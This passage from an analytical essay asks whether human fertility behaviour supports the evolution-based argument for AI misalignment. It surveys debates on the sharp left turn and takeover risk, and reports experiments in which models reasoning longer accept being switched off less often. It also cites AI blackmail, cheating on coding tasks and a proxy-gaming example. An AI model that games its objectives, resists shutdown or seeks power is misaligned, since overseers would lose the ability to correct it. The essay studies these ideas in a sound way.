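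A stronger wish for children is the easiest change for selection to produce, because the wish already exists, people differ in it, and some of the difference is genetic. A built-in concern for fitness itself would be much harder to produce. A commenter on Tekofsky's *Deprecated* compares it to squaring numbers. Selection couldn't easily give people a built-in ability to square numbers, but it could make them enjoy stacking and arranging objects, which would teach them how many stones cover a floor.

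People who love raising children would still miss some opportunities to reproduce. For instance, that love gives a man no reason to donate sperm. If sperm banks existed for long enough, selection would also favour men who liked knowing that they had children somewhere, until there were more willing donors than recipients.

Carlsmith argues that a great many long-term aims would give someone a reason to have descendants as a means to them. A fairly small change to ordinary values, such as extending everyday kindness into concern for the distant future, might therefore be enough to give people such a reason. He finds it plausible that ideological groups with long time horizons would eventually dominate, and observes that many of the groups that have come closest to maximizing reproduction already fit this description.

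Genes and religion could also work together. The same commenter suggests that selection might produce people who respond strongly to the cues of a particular high-fertility religion, such as Mormonism, which would give them the aim of having children. Among the Amish, people who dislike the way of life can leave, so over generations those who remain might become better suited to it. A larger share would then stay, making the group more likely to keep growing.

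Pronatalists who have children to spread a culture, as the Collinses do, come closest to using reproduction as a means to an end, though only children who keep the culture serve that end. Quiverfull parents who welcome each child as a blessing are more like people who value having many children, although their faith also gives them a reason to have them.

People who have children only as a means to another goal, such as spreading their culture, will switch if they find a better means, so this motive is an unreliable way of spreading genes. A couple who cared only about their culture would do better to look for converts if they could win five with the effort of raising one child. Parents who love children for their own sake wouldn't switch. Selection on genes should therefore favour a wish for children that doesn't depend on an argument, even in communities with very good arguments for having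 them.

### Conscious fitness-seekers as a backstop

Cannell claims that evolution has a last safeguard in case intelligent people stop reproducing. Some humans, he says, obviously pursue genetic fitness consciously, and the genes behind this behaviour would become more common if the other drives that lead to children failed too often. His examples are the old nobility, with their talk of bloodlines, and an imagined Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin. In an essay she later withdrew, Tekofsky similarly predicted that people who make major decisions with their future children in mind would soon be the majority, because sex drive and status now produce so few births.

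The mechanism is sound because it is the one described by the breeder's equation. But Cannell's examples are of people who wanted heirs and thriving families, and a strong wish for children would have the same effect without any conscious pursuit of fitness. "Soon" is also optimistic, because even with perfect transmission, a group that starts as a tenth of the population would take four generations to become a majority.

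One of Tekofsky's critics objected that her prediction describes what evolution selects for, not what any person is trying to do. Selection doesn't change what individuals want. A woman who at 30 prefers her work to having children may feel the same at 70. The population's average changes only because other people's descendants make up the next generation. Cannell accepts this but doesn't think it matters, because he judges success by the species and sees individual failures as part of evolution's search process.

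A commenter on his essay defended the same idea, calling natural selection "error correcting" because groups that have few children disappear quickly on an evolutionary timescale. Another replied that this helps only if evolutionary timescales are still the relevant ones. At 0.08 of a child per generation, selection would take almost four centuries to add one child to the average family. People can change how they live, and perhaps their own genes, many times before then.

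## What does this change in the evolution argument about AI?

The argument that human evolution is a warning about AI rests on four premises:

1. Selecting minds by some criterion need not produce minds that aim at that criterion.
2. Humans are an example, because selection favoured the spread of genes but people aim at other things.
3. The gap between what people do and what would best spread their genes grew as people became better at reasoning.
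4. Trained AI systems resemble humans in the ways that matter here.

If all four are true, an AI system may not aim at what its developers trained it to do, and the gap should grow as the system becomes more capable.

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which AI systems begin to work well in areas far beyond their training. Soares expected their alignment, the match between their aims and their makers' intentions, to fail then. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky's reason for expecting this. False beliefs lead to failed predictions, so experience tends to correct them, but nothing similar corrects a goal that happened to fit the training cases and doesn't fit new ones. Human skills therefore extended to Moon landings, while behaviour that had served fitness in the ancestral environment came to serve it less well.

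### Which premises the fertility cases affect

The first premise is only a claim that something is possible, so one example is enough to prove it. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), an essay that rejects most of the argument, accepts this premise. A commenter on the essay adds that the point doesn't depend on evolution, because even when a system does well in training, we don't know how, so we can't be sure what it will do in new situations.

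Most IVF patients aren't counterexamples to the second premise, because they want a child to raise. Pronatalists mostly hope that people they aren't related to will have children. Soares thinks people can care a great deal about having children without aiming at fitness, because parents would still love children who had no genomes.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* disagrees, arguing that most people want there to be future people like themselves, and that spreading genes amounts to passing on traits. An animal that made spare copies of its DNA in every cell would be no fitter for it. This is a good correction to the idea that a fitness maximizer would care about molecules. But adopters raise children who inherit none of their traits, and very few men donate sperm, so passing on traits is only part of what people want, and they pursue it only up to a point.

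Fertility treatment matters most for the third premise, which can be read in two ways. One is that better reasoning leads people to make choices that reduce their fitness. Contraception fits this reading, but IVF doesn't, because the effect of planning on fitness depends on whether people want more or fewer children than they would otherwise have.

The other reading is that people's opportunities to spread their genes have grown much faster than their use of those opportunities. This is true, and sperm banks and surrogates widen the gap, although the people who pass up these opportunities may want exactly what their ancestors wanted.

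Byrnes tells a story closer to this second reading. He replaces evolution with a fictional designer, Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to come close to maximizing their own fitness. Ev gives them drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain, checks that these work in the Africa of the time, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people are taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them and exploring video games instead of the countryside. Ev had seen animals behave oddly when the climate changed, but humans had changed their surroundings themselves. She had never made fitness an explicit goal for them, and Byrnes writes that this omission "started biting harder" as their power to reshape the world grew.

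A fertility clinic would probably surprise Ev as much as a contraceptive pill would, but the clinic would please her. Her surprise therefore shows that planners are hard to predict, not that they move away from fitness. This leaves only part of the third premise, that greater power makes an existing mismatch matter more.

### A wrong target and the power to pursue it

If planning only amplifies the goals an agent already has, a capable AI system is dangerous only if its goal is wrong. Suppose an AI system manages a charity's money and misdirects 2% of whatever it controls because its goal is slightly off. It wastes $20 if it controls $1,000 and $20 million if it controls $1 billion. Greater capability makes the loss a million times larger, but the loss comes from the wrong goal, since a system with the right goal would waste nothing in either case.

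Soares expects worse than this, arguing that the best way to achieve a goal is often extreme, and that two goals which agree in ordinary cases can differ widely at the extremes. Suppose the charity trained its system by rewarding it for photographs of children eating. The system may have learned to value either fed children or the photographs. As long as it can get photographs only by feeding children, both goals lead to the same behaviour. Once it can fake a convincing photograph for a penny, a system that values photographs will stop buying food, while one that values fed children will use the same skill to find cheaper food.

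People have drives of both kinds. Sexual desire is like the wish for photographs, because sex with contraception satisfies it without producing a child. The wish to raise a child is more like the wish to feed children, and people have used their new abilities to fulfil it. So it matters a great deal which kind of aim training gives an AI system, and we can't infer that from its capabilities.

Soares claims that if an AI's objectives included goodness in the way human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. A man who has two children but could have had 100 by donating sperm has had 2% of the children he could have had. An AI that served human welfare to the same extent would sincerely do some good but leave almost all of the possible good undone. That would be a great loss but not necessarily a disaster. It would be a disaster if the AI's other aims led it to compete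 with people for something they need, such as land or energy.

### Human numbers as a sign of success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell argues that human evolution, usually cited as a failure of alignment, is an example of its success. He measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. He also argues that if intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that died out, and he knows of none.

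Critics in the comments replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total number of copies. One imagined a gene that helps its carriers but harms the whole species. Suppose that carriers always leave 10% more daughters than other females, but that everyone leaves fewer as the gene spreads. At first, carriers leave 1.1 daughters each and the others leave 1. When nearly everyone has the gene, carriers leave 0.88 and the others 0.8, so the gene is still becoming more common even though the species is dying out.

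Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and species, and that organisms have evolved defences against genes that spread at their expense. A critic replied that most selection takes place among genes within a species. The critic also objected to looking at an extreme result of a search and then declaring that it was the goal all along, because nothing could then count as a failure.

The critics are right about selection, and the choice of measure matters more than Cannell allows. One commenter suggested total body mass. Cattle do even better than humans by that measure, but only because people breed them for food, which few people would consider a good future for themselves.

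Cannell's better point is that people who fear extinction have to show more than an imperfect match between an AI's aims and ours, because human aims match evolutionary fitness imperfectly and humans have not gone extinct. But the human species can survive when some people have no children, because others have large families. Cannell accepts that the comparison fails if a single AI system quickly takes over the world, since there would be no others to make up for its faults.

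Grace measures success by continued existence, which applies to ideas, tools and rocks as well as genes. Spreading to other galaxies would be an extraordinary success by that standard, even though people would be acting on drives that evolved for a very different life.

Critics call this a change of criterion. They also point out that survival helps with almost any goal, so an agent's success at surviving is little evidence that it has the goal its makers intended. If Grace's argument carries over to AI, it suggests that AI systems will be good at continuing to exist, which won't do much to reassure anyone worried about what they will do. Byrnes thinks there may be no right way to extend evolution's criterion. If people replaced their DNA with a more durable molecule, one version of Ev would be delighted and another appalled, even though both would have designed the same ancient humans.

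### The 2025 debate over the comparison

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Its fourth chapter uses evolution to argue that training has complicated and unpredictable effects on what a mind ends up wanting. One example is sucralose, an almost calorie-free sweetener that people invented to satisfy their taste for sugar.

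The philosopher MacAskill replied that developers have several advantages over evolution. Developers try to make AI behave well in new situations, whereas evolution did not select creatures for their ability to maximize fitness in unfamiliar surroundings. They can test a system in a wide range of environments, including ones designed to make it fail. They can shape its behaviour in much finer detail and partly examine its inner workings. They can also train it not to seek power or copies of itself, while evolution strongly favoured reproduction.

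Defenders of the book answered that these are advantages of the whole development process, while the comparison concerns a single round of training. They added that the book doesn't rest on evolution alone. It also argues that some faults will appear only after an AI has thought for a long time, changed itself or built other AIs, when it may be too late to fix them. Developers also can't safely test how a system would behave if it really could take over the world, though they can give it a little power at a time or try to fool it into thinking it has more.

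*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Bensinger, 2025) restates the argument without evolution. It argues that training for success tends to produce many internal drives that happen to balance out in training, that current systems show signs of such drives, and that developers' fixes tend to hide problems without removing their causes. For example, a restriction that works in English can fail once the user switches to Portuguese. MacAskill responded that the risk of an AI takeover is high but not overwhelming, giving 1% to 40% as an example, and asked how anyone could be confident that all current safety work will be insufficient.

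The history of family planning gives MacAskill some support. People in foraging societies limited their families long before modern contraception, so anyone who had asked them about their wishes could have predicted that many would use a reliable method. If greater capability mainly amplifies existing aims, developers can learn something useful by examining a system's aims while it is still weak. But behaviour alone may not reveal those aims. When sex usually led to children, an observer could not easily have told how much people wanted each. In a similar case, developers would need to look inside the system or find a test in which the two aims lead to different choices.

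In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the three founders of the AI company Mechanize, make a more basic objection to the comparison. They point out that selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and none of what a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the usual way of training AI, directly adjusts all of a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They think this resembles how a person learns more closely than evolution does. If you raise someone in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral, you can predict fairly well that they will think so too.

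The religious communities described earlier are a good test of this because they deliberately teach children to value large families. Most Amish and Haredi children stay in their communities as adults and have large families, which suggests that direct teaching can instil an aim much more reliably than selection instilled a concern for fitness. But parents and neighbours keep reinforcing the lesson throughout life, and about 15% leave anyway. Whether a similar failure rate would be tolerable in AI depends on how much harm one failure could do.

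Barnett and colleagues also object that the book's examples of AI misbehaviour, such as blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, look human rather than alien. A commenter replied that an aim doesn't have to be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims could also cause a disaster. That reply is sound, and the fertility cases support it, because the men who fathered children by deceiving patients or recipients had ordinary human motives and unusual opportunities to act on them.

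*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* (2025) argues that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals for a purpose than like natural selection. Dog breeders choose what to select for and can change course when they dislike the result. But dogs don't invent new ways of satisfying their drives, as people did with contraception and as a very capable AI might.

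### How closely the outer process supervises

Quintin Pope, another critic of the comparison, stresses how little control evolution had over learning. He calculates that a brain updating twice a second makes more than a billion updates in twenty years, while evolution makes roughly one per generation. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Human abilities then grew suddenly because culture let people pass on what they had learned. AI training has no comparable loss of learning to overcome, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same sudden jump.

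He also denies that modern people are like a system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. Each person's brain learns from scratch in the world it is born into. Someone born in 1995 grew up knowing about both the pill and IVF. On this view, a difference between modern and ancient behaviour shows what happens when similar brains receive different training, and is weak evidence of how one trained system will cope with a new situation.

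*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) treats the disagreement as a matter of degree. It defines "slack" as the room a learner has to manoeuvre before its training process corrects it. Evolution left humans an enormous amount, because it can't correct a woman who decides not to have children and can only make her traits rarer in the next generation. An AI system whose developers check every answer has very little slack, while one that chooses its own training data could have a lot. A commenter doubted that this would settle the argument, because people on Soares's side would still ask whether developers can and will use their control well.

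Byrnes also thinks supervision is central. He summarizes the optimists' case, which he attributes to Pope and Beren Millidge, as the claim that knowing what you want is easier than knowing how to get it. For example, a person who doesn't know how to make a plague can still be firmly against making one. The wish for children carried over to IVF in this way, because people could want what fertility clinics offered without having evolved with them.

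Byrnes replies that an AI's good motives might not survive repeated discoveries that change its options and its understanding of the world. That could happen, but IVF is one example of an old aim surviving a radical change in the means of achieving it.

### Experiments on AI models

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that researchers no longer need evolution as a guide because they can study AI systems directly. Nobody with reports from the battlefield would estimate the deaths in a current war from the average of past wars. Two recent sets of experiments tested what happens when models reason for longer, and one also compared models of different sizes.

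*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) presents tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one, the prompt mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematical puzzles, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% when it reasoned at length. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this.

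These models were still trying to answer the question, so the results show worse reasoning rather than a change of aim. A test of attitudes to being switched off comes closer to measuring aims. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. For OpenAI's o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at about 71–72%. Most of the other safety tests showed little change or no clear pattern. If longer reasoning led models away from their training by default, we would expect all three models to move in the same direction. The switch-off test also records answers about an imaginary situation, which may differ from what the models would do in a real one.

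Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being inconsistent. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far a model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". This share can rise even as a model improves. If squared bias falls from 0.04 to 0.01 and variance from 0.12 to 0.06, total error falls from 0.16 to 0.07, but error-incoherence rises from 75% to 86%.

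People's plans for children can go wrong in both ways. On average, the American women described earlier had fewer children than they planned, which resembles bias, although some had more than planned and others had fewer. But nobody can rerun a woman's life 30 times to see whether she would always fall short.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and safety tests. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from inconsistency. Long attempts at the same science question or programming task were also less consistent than short ones, though about equally successful on average, so the extra time that harder questions take doesn't fully explain the pattern.

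As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging several answers made one OpenAI model more consistent, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

In the experiment closest to the evolution argument, Hägele and colleagues trained small models of various sizes to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface step by step. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point. Both bias and variance fell with size, but bias fell much faster, so the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. In this setting, greater capability brought models closer to what training rewarded, which is the opposite of what the default-divergence view predicts.

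The experiment is weak evidence about the human case, though. The models learned by copying a program that already had the right objective, whereas early humans had no example of someone calculating their fitness. The models also had no chance to find a substitute for the lowest point, as people found a substitute for sex that leads to pregnancy. The language models date from 2025 or earlier, and reasoning longer about one question is very different from planning over a lifetime.

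Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they make an exception for cases where developers train a system for the wrong thing. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes a day: 60 from inconsistency, 30 from not having fully learned its training objective, and 10 from a flaw in the objective itself. A much more capable system might stop making the first 90 but would still make the last 10, and more reliably.
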